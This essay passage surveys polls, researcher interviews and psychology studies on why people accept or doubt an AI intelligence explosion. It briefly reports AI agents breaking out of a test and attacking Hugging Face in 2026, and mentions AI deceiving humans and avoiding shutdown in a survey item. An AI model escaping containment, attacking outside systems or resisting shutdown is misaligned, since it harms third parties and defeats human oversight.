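The fear also seems to have little effect on people's priorities. In The Argument's poll, 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. While 27 per cent of voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity, 25 per cent of voters thought so but didn't name AI as a top issue. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else, though rounding could change the first number by several points.

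Perhaps respondents thought extinction was a long way off, or that voting couldn't prevent it. They may also have meant something weaker by "likely" than a forecaster would.

Most people's worries about AI start with more ordinary harms than an intelligence explosion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* found that voters tended to worry more about economic disruption than about losing control of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, in which people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others, which doesn't require superintelligence.

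Fear of AI and belief that its progress will accelerate don't always go together, as two Associated Press interviews in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* show. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, thought that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own", and said the speed didn't really bother her. A poll about fear would count Theusch as fearful but might well miss Opp, even though she is closer to believing in a self-reinforcing process.

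### Where the public and the experts differ

The polls do not fit very well with the view that experts understand the danger while the public is complacent, or with the opposite view that films have alarmed the public while experts know better.

In the best-known comparison of experts and the public, published in 2025, Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions. The experts were much more hopeful than the public about what AI would do for the economy and for people's lives. Pew's February 2026 survey covered only the public, so it can't show whether the gap has changed.

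Elon University's *Poll* (2025) found a similar gap. From 17 to 20 July 2025, it asked 1,005 adults questions that several hundred experts had already answered. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about AI's effect on curiosity, creative thinking and decision-making, and more likely to answer "don't know". The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), which ran both studies for the university, warns that rapid changes in AI between the two surveys might explain some of the difference.

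The public, however, expects high-level machine intelligence sooner than experts do. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* cites an older study by Toby Walsh in which the median AI expert expected a 50% chance of it by 2061 and the median non-expert by 2039. In GovAI's survey of the public, people with computing or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates than those without, but still earlier than AI researchers had given in 2016. The GovAI and 2016 surveys used different definitions, which could explain part of the gap.

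The public expects advanced AI earlier than researchers do and expects less good from it. People who know little about the obstacles may find it easy to imagine that a machine that already writes essays will soon do everything else, whereas many researchers work on those obstacles. The public may expect less good because it thinks of lost jobs while researchers think of useful tools. These differences don't show whether the public would accept that r is above 1, and no pollster seems to have asked both groups that question in any form.

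Even forecast dates are best compared within a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) uses a panel designed for such comparisons, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

### Whether party and age divide people

Americans disagree along party lines about many scientific questions, and might also be expected to do so about AI. The table below shows party differences in several polls, in per cent. For the Politico poll, the columns show people who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024.

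| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 48 | 57 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71 | 66 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 72 | 61 |
| AI development should pause | Politico, September 2026 | 58 | 44 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October 2026 | about 75 | about 50 |

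In October 2025, the share of Republicans who expected AI to destroy humanity was nine points higher than the share of Democrats. In September 2026, the share who saw at least a moderate risk of this was 11 points higher among Harris voters than among Trump voters. The partisan gap may have reversed, perhaps because Trump had rejected an AI slowdown and his supporters followed him. But the two questions also differ, since a Democrat could see a moderate risk of destruction without thinking it likely. Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17 per cent thought it almost certain.

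Other polls have found only small divisions in how people see the danger. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6 per cent saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. It concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists. CBS News found in September 2026 that views still didn't closely follow party or age. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that technology of any kind, not only AI, would end the human race.

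The parties disagree more about what to do. Among Trump voters in the Politico poll, 61 per cent saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but only 44 per cent wanted a pause, and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. One reason may be competition with China. A Republican and a Democrat who agree on the chance of a disaster could still disagree about a pause if one of them thinks China would carry on. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with other countries, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

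Support for a pause also depends on how the pollster describes it. The Future of Life Institute found 64 per cent in favour of an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe, while Politico found 48 per cent in favour of a pause and 22 per cent undecided. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most preferred to slow it down.

Age makes a difference in some polls, but not always in the same direction. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 58 per cent of people aged 30 to 44 and 59 per cent of those aged 45 to 64 feared that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 45 per cent of younger adults and 47 per cent of older ones. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60, and Fox News found voters under 30 more supportive of a slower pace than those over 65. But the YouGov (2026) survey for The Economist found younger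 adults slightly more content with the pace than older ones. Sex may matter as much as party affiliation, since 58 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

### Two kinds of knowledge about AI

Both sides often say that people who knew more about AI would agree with them. The Future of Life Institute's survey supports either side, depending on how we measure knowledge.

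The institute tested respondents on whether AI can already do each of 16 things. Among the highest scorers, 79 per cent called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers. The highest scorers were also more likely to think somebody would develop it (77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent).

The pattern reversed when people rated their own knowledge. Thirty-six per cent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge thought that something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who claimed a basic understanding. People who used AI daily were also unusually willing to support unrestricted development. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults conducted from 5 July to 1 August 2026, may help explain this, as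 it found that using AI seemed to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

However, the institute's test may partly measure worry. Its questions included whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer to both was yes. Someone who already feared AI would find those questions easier than someone who thought of it as a tool for writing emails. The high scorers were also older, richer and better educated than average, so knowledge of AI may not be what makes them cautious.

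People who have worked in technology seem no less worried about human extinction than the general public. YouGov found that 43 per cent of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all adults.

### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the website Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed. If dramatic events persuade people that AI is running out of control, these should have.

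None of the polls we have asked the same question before and after the break-ins, which is what measuring a change in opinion requires. The closest are questions about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, before the break-ins, 63 per cent said "too quickly" and 19 per cent "about the right pace". In AP-NORC's October poll, 64 per cent said "too fast" and 27 per cent "about right". These results are hard to compare because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent, which could suggest that concern had fallen.

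Small differences between questions can hide a real change. YouGov found 71 per cent saying "too fast" on 9–11 May 2026. Three weeks later, using similar but not identical wording, it found 71 per cent among Democrats, 66 per cent among Republicans and 59 per cent among independents, which implies a total of about 65 per cent. This six-point drop has no obvious cause and is as large as many of the effects we might hope to detect. It is also a reason to be careful about the party gap, which was five points in the later YouGov poll and about 25 in AP-NORC's. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have made AI a party issue over the summer, but we can't be sure until one pollster repeats the same question.

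Pollsters who repeated their questions found worry rising before the break-ins. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found 70 per cent the following March. YouGov (2025) reported that concern about AI ending the human race had risen from 37 per cent in March 2025. A difference between a poll from 2025 and one from September 2026 may therefore reflect a trend that started long before the break-ins.

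Some answers in the September polls may also have reflected that week's news rather than lasting beliefs. Amodei published his call on 12 September, and Public First began questioning people for Politico the next day.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best baseline for a proper test. The centre put many of the same questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and to 1,320 in June and July, finishing on 19 July. OpenAI says it learned the next day that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the centre asks those questions again, it can compare the answers with two sets collected before almost anyone knew about the incident.

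## Interviews with researchers and comparisons with religious belief

Polls can count the people who reject an intelligence explosion, but they rarely show why. In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about their reasoning, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Field asked whether AI would automate AI research, whether an explosion would follow, and how the researchers' colleagues talked about it. Field defined an explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, reports the results.

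### Who agreed to talk

Field invited 182 people, and about 14 per cent accepted. Seven of the participants had written papers found by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have brought in some sceptics. But researchers who find the idea silly are unlikely to write papers about it, attend a workshop on self-improving models or spend an hour discussing it. The interviews are therefore useful for understanding researchers' reasons, but they are a poor guide to how common each view is.

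Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profit organisations. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, while every participant at the leading companies was a research scientist. Any comparison between companies and universities is therefore partly a comparison between established researchers and students.

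Field alone read the transcripts and devised the categories. The researchers gave the anonymised transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to place participants on charts, for example by whether they saw a clear path to automated research. Nobody measured how often a second human reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. In one passage, all but one participant accept that AI might improve itself autonomously, while in another, two clearly dismiss the idea. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expect companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves, but in the chart on this subject, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer do. The questions behind these figures may have differed slightly, but it would be unwise to rely on any count to within a person or two.

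### Many doubts but little rejection

Even allowing for that, only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Two people from universities, perhaps the same two, disliked the term "intelligence explosion", but everyone else was willing to discuss an explosion, or at least to speculate about one, as the natural result of automating AI research. Yet 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Many participants accepted that AI might improve AI but doubted that the loop would be strong enough to run away, which is much the same as doubting that r is above 1. Field also made doubts easy to express by asking participants whether they were "skeptical of parts" of the idea.

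Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student added that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data and miss what is exceptional. A company researcher also thought judgement was crucial but was more hopeful. This researcher said that models had until recently been unable to evaluate and rank their own answers, and that once they could do so well enough, human time would no longer limit progress.

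The student and the company researcher might settle their disagreement by testing AI, since both views depend on how well it can judge research. A researcher at another large technology company suggested such a test, and might agree that an explosion was getting closer if models got better at evaluating ideas in fields whose papers they hadn't trained on. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's two case studies of AI agents doing research fit the student's view.

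Twenty participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the other risks. A person can hold this view and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

### Why companies and universities disagree

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher complained of an "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change that people could watch as it happened.

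A former company researcher attributed the division to first-hand experience. People inside the companies remember what the systems were like two and four years earlier, and they remember the arguments people made at the time, which "just turned out to be false". If so, company researchers are more inclined to believe in an imminent intelligence explosion because they know more. But they have mostly watched human researchers improve AI with a rapidly growing supply of computers. That is good evidence that progress has been fast, but much weaker evidence of what AI would achieve by itself with a fixed supply.

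Other participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. The two groups would then differ even if nobody had learned anything at work. Separating experience from selection would require interviewing the same researchers before and after they changed jobs, but Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed each person only once. The four who had left a leading company come closest to a test. They had the same inside experience but mixed views of the path ahead, so experience doesn't always produce conviction. Four people are too few to establish much, though, and some may have left because they already had doubts.

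Participants also thought that universities reward criticism. The professor who expected AI to do a PhD student's work described the attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that academics who brought up an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher believed that they could lose funding over it.

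Academics expressed more doubt than company researchers even in anonymous interviews, where they had less reason to hide their beliefs, so fear of ridicule probably isn't the whole explanation. Over time, that fear may also discourage people from thinking about the subject in the first place. One student doubted that most AI researchers ever consider it. Participants at the companies, by contrast, said they discussed it regularly and that their leaders encouraged them to.

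The more sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Anonymity helps here too, since a research scientist speaking in confidence has no investor to impress, but it doesn't prevent sincere wishful thinking. Someone whose salary and shares depend on AI becoming enormously important may find the arguments for an explosion more convincing than they otherwise would. To test this, an interviewer would need to know how much each person stood to gain, which wasn't on Field's list of questions.

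National differences are the least certain of the explanations, because participants were mostly describing what other people think. A professor in China said that users of the social network Weibo thought an explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies just wanted to make money from applications. Participants with experience of Europe, particularly Germany and Britain, also described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates for human-level AI. This does not necessarily contradict the professor's account, which was about what would happen after human-level AI arrived, and many of those researchers may work in America.

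The interviews are good evidence that researchers offer these explanations for one another's beliefs, and that talk of an explosion is more acceptable in the companies than in universities. They can't show how much of the division each explanation accounts for. Seven interviewees came from the leading companies and nine from universities, so a few different volunteers could have changed the pattern.

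### Gates's interviews before ChatGPT

An earlier and larger set of interviews gives some idea of whether the division is new. In February and March 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences and found the other five through recommendations. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released the first 11 conversations, Gates explains that the interviewees were paid and had received an unsolicited email, which didn't mention AI safety. Even so, Gates thought the very low response rate had biased the sample towards friendly people.

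Gates asked mainly about the arrival and dangers of general AI, described in the interviews as AI that might be able to replace all current human jobs. Seventy-three of the 97 interviewees said at some point that it would come. About a third of these expected it within fifty years, and some thought it would take more than two hundred. About a fifth of all the interviewees thought it would never come, most commonly because they couldn't see how current progress would lead there. These researchers were much less specialised than Field's, so comparing the two studies is a poor way to measure how opinion changed. Still, the subject seemed remote to many working researchers in early 2022.

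In the 2022 interviews, researchers in industry tended to expect general AI somewhat sooner than academics did, although the pattern was weak and didn't extend to those who thought it would never come. Some of this division may therefore predate the coding agents that now impress company researchers. That makes selection or workplace culture a little more plausible as part of the explanation, but the industry interviewees were drawn from industry in general, and few can have had inside knowledge of the most advanced systems.

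Five or six months later, Gates asked the researchers whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 51 per cent said it had. The study had no comparison group, and people may tell a friendly interviewer what they think the interviewer hopes to hear. But if one hour of conversation can have even a fraction of that effect, years among colleagues who discuss an explosion as a practical matter, or who laugh at it, could have a large one. Gates later also studied the effect of reading materials on researchers.

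### Salvation by computer

Critics of the Singularity often call the belief a religion. The scholar Robert Geraci has made the most detailed case for a resemblance. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular books on robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He finds three shared features: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope that people will live there in purified bodies.

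Geraci's main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and they fit the comparison well. Both complain that human bodies limit the mind, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Both expect a new world of intelligent machines, which people will enter by "uploading" their minds into computers. They also expect computers to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. In the religious texts, God has arranged all this in advance, while Moravec and Kurzweil see it as the inevitable result of evolution and technological progress. Geraci and Robinson add that this way of thinking rests on a sharp division between mind and body, like the one between software and hardware.

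Kurzweil also has a personal reason to hope for this. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about him, describes how his father, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and memories from living people's brains to create a program he can talk to as if it were his father. He says this loss first led him to explore what future technology might do.

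Grief may well have affected his forecasts. But even if it explains why he looked for a way to bring back the dead, it may not explain why he thinks machines will be able to improve themselves. It explains even less about people with no such hopes. If fear of death were a common reason to expect advanced AI soon, we might expect older researchers to give earlier dates, but Gates found no clear relation between age and date. This is a weak test, since the average interviewee was about 31 and the oldest about 56.

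Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that beliefs like Moravec's result from the Jewish and Christian ideas that surround people in the West, even those who have stopped believing in God. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to be sacred. Factories there sometimes introduced their first industrial robots with a Shinto ceremony, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Machines could therefore have religious meaning without anyone expecting them to end the present world.

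Geraci's theory is a reasonable account of where Moravec and Kurzweil found their images. To explain who believes what, it needs evidence that he doesn't supply, such as a survey comparing people with different religious upbringings. The existing data are mixed. The Chinese scepticism that Field's participant described would fit the theory, but the earlier dates given by researchers educated in Asia don't fit it very well.

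Geraci's comparison also fits only some forms of the belief. I. J. Good's argument and the modern versions based on r do not involve uploading, resurrection or eternal life, so an economist could accept them without expecting to live forever. People who expect AI to kill everyone do not look forward to a heavenly new world either, though *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to them. If the comparison includes both hope for paradise and fear of extinction, almost anyone who expects a very large change will resemble a religious believer in some way.

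In 2010, Geraci deliberately set aside whether the predictions would come true. In *Engineering Prophecies*, from 2018, he argues that the religious parallel casts doubt on them because no apocalyptic vision has yet been fulfilled. This repeats the argument from failed doomsdays and has the same weaknesses. He also concedes that measurable technological progress is more promising evidence than a vision in the night. His main objection is that the technology still had so far to go. Kurzweil was then leading a team at Google that built a tool to suggest quick replies to emails, and Geraci thought godlike machines were a very long way from that. AI now writes most of Anthropic's approved code, which is still far from godlike but much closer to the work of building AI than answering emails is.

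### Whether believers rely on faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, more directly accuse believers in the Singularity of fideism, which means believing on faith, without sufficient argument or evidence. They look for the two usual alternatives to faith, a rationalist case built on secure reasoning and an empiricist case built on observation, and find neither. They add that religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as wishful thinking even in religion, and they doubt that anyone should take it seriously in science and engineering. They criticize the grounds for the belief but allow that the Singularity might still happen.

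One of their targets was David Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that can complete infinitely many steps of a calculation. If human minds worked like that, an ordinary computer could never match them, so the premise isn't certain. But Chalmers never claimed that it was. Most reasonable beliefs about the future are uncertain without being matters of faith, so a test that counts every unproven belief as faith will misclassify many of them.

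Vernor Vinge gave much the same reply. He thought pure reasoning had little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not deny that some believers were "somewhat fideistic", and he welcomed it. He said entrepreneurs without any faith would have fewer failures, but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful inventions. His argument defends faith as a motive for trying things but gives no reason to believe a forecast.

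A commenter in the forum thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* found it odd to accuse believers in the Singularity of relying on faith. Selmer Bringsjord had tried to refute their arguments, so he evidently knew they had some. Someone who believes because of a bad argument is mistaken, but is not believing without an argument. The accusation is most plausible for people who are completely certain, or who have absorbed the belief from friends and never examined it. It makes little sense for a researcher who has read the arguments on both sides and puts the chance at 20 per cent.

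The evidence has also changed since the Bringsjords wrote. They suggested as a milestone a computer that could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function, which Vinge thought even the software of 2012 might manage. Today's AI systems write much more complicated programs from instructions in ordinary English. Believers can also cite estimates of r and records of how much research work AI does. A critic may fairly say that the estimates are too uncertain to justify confidence, but the Bringsjords made the stronger claim that there was no evidence.

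Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, from about 2014, has aged in a similar way. It called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds" and a faith that relied on science fiction in place of evidence. In support, it quoted the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, who said that researchers were only building better specialised systems. He pointed out that IBM's Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy! but couldn't play chess or drive a car. That was a sensible observation at the time, but a single language model can now write a poem, explain a legal contract and fix a computer program, so the argument no longer holds as stated. A startup founder in Field's interviews made a more modest version of it, that models are still very good at some things and much weaker at others, and might get stuck wherever they lack the skill to improve themselves. Popular Science's sharper criticism, that science-fiction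 writers tend to leave out how the machine became intelligent, still applies to anyone who expects an explosion without explaining how it would happen.

### What motives can tell us

The science journalist John Horgan begins *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by saying that he is perpetually astonished by smart people who believe preposterous things. His examples are the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war, inequality and climate change, and he asked Yudkowsky why this was wrong.

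Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He said that whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion or stalls depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapists in either case, so finding an escapist among the believers is almost no evidence about the algorithms. He gave the example of a child who fears there are goblins in the closet. A rational person would open the door and look rather than dismiss the goblins because only foolish people believe in them.

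Researchers' motives don't change the facts about an intelligence explosion, but most people can't check those facts themselves. They have to rely on what researchers tell them, so the motives matter. Suppose that if r is above 1, the condition for an explosion, 30 out of every 100 researchers will expect one, 20 because of the evidence and 10 because they find the idea exciting. If r is below 1, only 5 will expect an explosion because of misleading evidence, but 10 will still expect one because the idea excites them, making 15 in total. Someone who began with an even chance that r is above 1 and then met a randomly chosen researcher who expected an explosion should raise that chance to 67 per cent. Without the excited believers, the figure would be 80 per cent. Their presence makes a researcher's belief in an explosion weaker evidence for one, but it is still evidence for one.

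Comparisons with religion can also lead a critic to misjudge what someone believes. Horgan admits that his first interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagree about nearly everything except that machines could greatly surpass people. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody can use trends in computer hardware to predict when such machines will arrive. He doesn't expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines, and he thinks the outcome will be bad unless people work hard to make it good. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

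His wife Brienne, whom Horgan also questioned, compared being asked whether she believed in the Singularity to being asked whether she "believed in" robotic trucks. She confidently forecast both robotic trucks and an intelligence explosion, but she would hesitate to say she believed in "robotruckism" if that were the name of a whole set of economic and social doctrines. A question worded with "believe in" prompts people to answer as members of a movement, which may put off some who accept the forecast.

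The comparison with religion is especially provocative in Yudkowsky's circle. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a study of thought experiments about the Singularity, describes communities that aim to perfect human reasoning and look down on religion, yet return to religious themes and stories. To members, being told they have a religion means they have failed at what they care about most. This gives them good reason to check whether the comparison is true, but also a motive to reject it too quickly.

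### Failed dates and the flying saucers

Some critics expect believers in the Singularity to keep their faith when its predicted dates pass, as members of a doomsday cult supposedly do. The usual evidence is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small American group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood in 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, neither came, and the members became more committed and began to seek converts. The book helped popularize cognitive dissonance, the idea that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with the facts and may reduce it by defending the beliefs harder.

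Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, re-examined the case using newly unsealed archives and reached the opposite conclusion. Martin took back her prediction, her group dissolved, and the attempts to win converts stopped. Not everyone accepts that this overturns the older research. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, as quoted by the blog SocraticGadfly (2025), calls Kelly's paper relatively narrow but agrees that it exposes many ethical breaches. Cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one group, but the group was the most famous example of people believing more strongly after a prophecy failed, and it is no longer a safe one to cite.

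It would fit the Singularity only loosely in any case. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, are still in the future. Good did give a later date, but he did so when his first was still 13 years away. In 1962, as *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts, he thought that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978, and in 1965 he wrote of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He may have changed his mind, or been thinking of a machine that would be harder to build.

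### Reasons to disbelieve

Sceptics have motives too, although critics of the Singularity discuss them much less. The fear that AI will leave people without work or make them irrelevant comes up in six of Field's transcripts. A researcher who has spent twenty years acquiring a skill has a reason to hope that no machine will soon do it better. But the professor in China who said "You become irrelevant" also expected companies to remove people from AI research by any means they could, so this fear didn't prevent belief in at least one case.

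Academics can gain a reputation for good judgement by dismissing an exaggerated claim. If they dismiss one that later comes true, their reputation seldom suffers much, because so many colleagues will have made the same mistake. At an AI company, someone who worries aloud about an intelligence explosion may impress management. People in both groups can say what their colleagues reward while sincerely thinking that they are following the evidence.

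Commercial motives are equally hard to interpret. Religion News Service quotes the writer Adam Becker, who argues that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity serve the same interests as those who promise that it will solve every problem. Both groups make the technology sound immensely powerful, which may help to sell it. But predictions of disaster also encourage governments to restrict AI, so a company that cared only about sales might prefer to call its product useful but unremarkable. If greed could explain either message, it doesn't help us decide who is right.

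Michael Anissimov, who defended the Singularity against the Bringsjords, applied the comparison with religion to sceptics. He accused them of "human exceptionalism", the feeling that people have something special that no machine could ever have, and likened it to the old belief in an immaterial soul. His comparison fits some sceptics, as Geraci's fits Kurzweil, but it doesn't apply to an economist who thinks that the brain is a machine and that r is about one half.

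Yudkowsky told Horgan that explaining opponents' psychology never works, but later in the same interview he did it himself. He said he was struggling against people's "sense of eternal normality", their feeling that a civilisation only a few decades old is all that makes sense and will last for ever. He may well be right that many people feel this way, but by his own argument they would feel it whether or not an explosion was coming.

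## Experiments on intuition about growth and detailed scenarios

Yudkowsky told Horgan that people have a "sense of eternal normality". This was a guess about psychology, and psychologists have tested several similar ones. Their experiments use pollution, epidemics, elections and imaginary people, and hardly any mention AI. The results can explain beliefs about an intelligence explosion only if people judge forecasts about AI much as they judge forecasts about a virus.

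### Underestimating exponential growth

Ray Kurzweil attributes disbelief to the way people "intuitively assume that the current rate of progress will continue", even if they have lived long enough to see it rise (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*). He thinks progress is exponential, multiplying by the same factor in every period, and he expects the 21st century to bring 20,000 years of progress instead of 100.

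In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed psychology students a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the correct answer is roughly 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave a figure less than half the correct one, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

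The students didn't simply extend the last year's rise in a straight line. Adding that rise of 93 for each of five more years gives an index of 613. According to Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, most people behaved as if they had noticed the growth but used only about a fifth of the true exponent. That would take the index to about 400, leaving aside a second factor that varied from person to person. When shown graphs, people used only about 4 per cent of the exponent.

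Timmers and Wagenaar then tested series that shrink. Run backwards, for example, the pollution index starts at 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and five years after that it is 3. When 35 students in Utrecht extrapolated other shrinking series, the errors were much smaller, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. An argument for an intelligence explosion can also be stated in terms of either growing or shrinking numbers. If r is 1.5, software efficiency goes 1, 2, 4, 8 while the doubling times go 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 months. The analogy suggests that readers would grasp the shrinking doubling times more accurately, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

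*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports experiments on how Americans judged the growth of COVID-19 cases. In one, conducted in March 2020, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. In another, all participants were told that cases were doubling every three days and had to predict the number 15 days later, after a 32-fold increase. Those who first wrote down an estimate for every third day along the way gave final answers 173 per cent higher than those who estimated only the final number, and were more willing to support social distancing.

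Someone who works through a table of doublings might likewise find an explosion more believable than someone who only hears the value of r. But writing out the steps corrects the arithmetic without helping anyone decide whether the doubling will continue.

Conservatives underestimated the virus's growth more than liberals did, and Lammers and colleagues link this difference to Donald Trump's remarks playing down the outbreak. Some apparent errors in arithmetic may therefore come from whom people listen to.

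In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other people to predict the COVID-19 pandemic's impact by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts did better than even the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic's extent. They may have misjudged government policy or the chance of a second wave, so the study doesn't isolate intuition about growth.

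People are also overconfident in their answers. *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of their Errors?*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, reports an experiment in which participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even with money at stake. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the people who knew least about exponential growth were especially confident. If the same is true of AI, it might explain why some of the people who told Nielsen that the Singularity was nonsense were so sure.

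More data does not always help people extrapolate exponential growth, as *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* reports. Living through rapid growth may help more. Lammers and colleagues mention a study in which experience of Israel's hyperinflation seemed to make people's errors easier to correct. The former company researcher whom Field interviewed similarly claimed that people inside AI companies believe in rapid progress because they have watched it.

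### How far this supports Kurzweil

The experiments show that many people would underestimate exponential progress in AI if it continued, but not that it will continue. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the right answer because they had generated the numbers from a formula, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about which formula applies. A sceptic who thinks r is 0.7 may be calculating correctly when they expect each doubling to take longer than the last.

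Small disagreements about a growth rate can matter more than errors of intuition. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* gave participants a scenario in which a country has 974 cases of a disease. After 30 days, cases reach about a million if they grow by 26 per cent a day, but only about 13,000 if they grow by 9 per cent.

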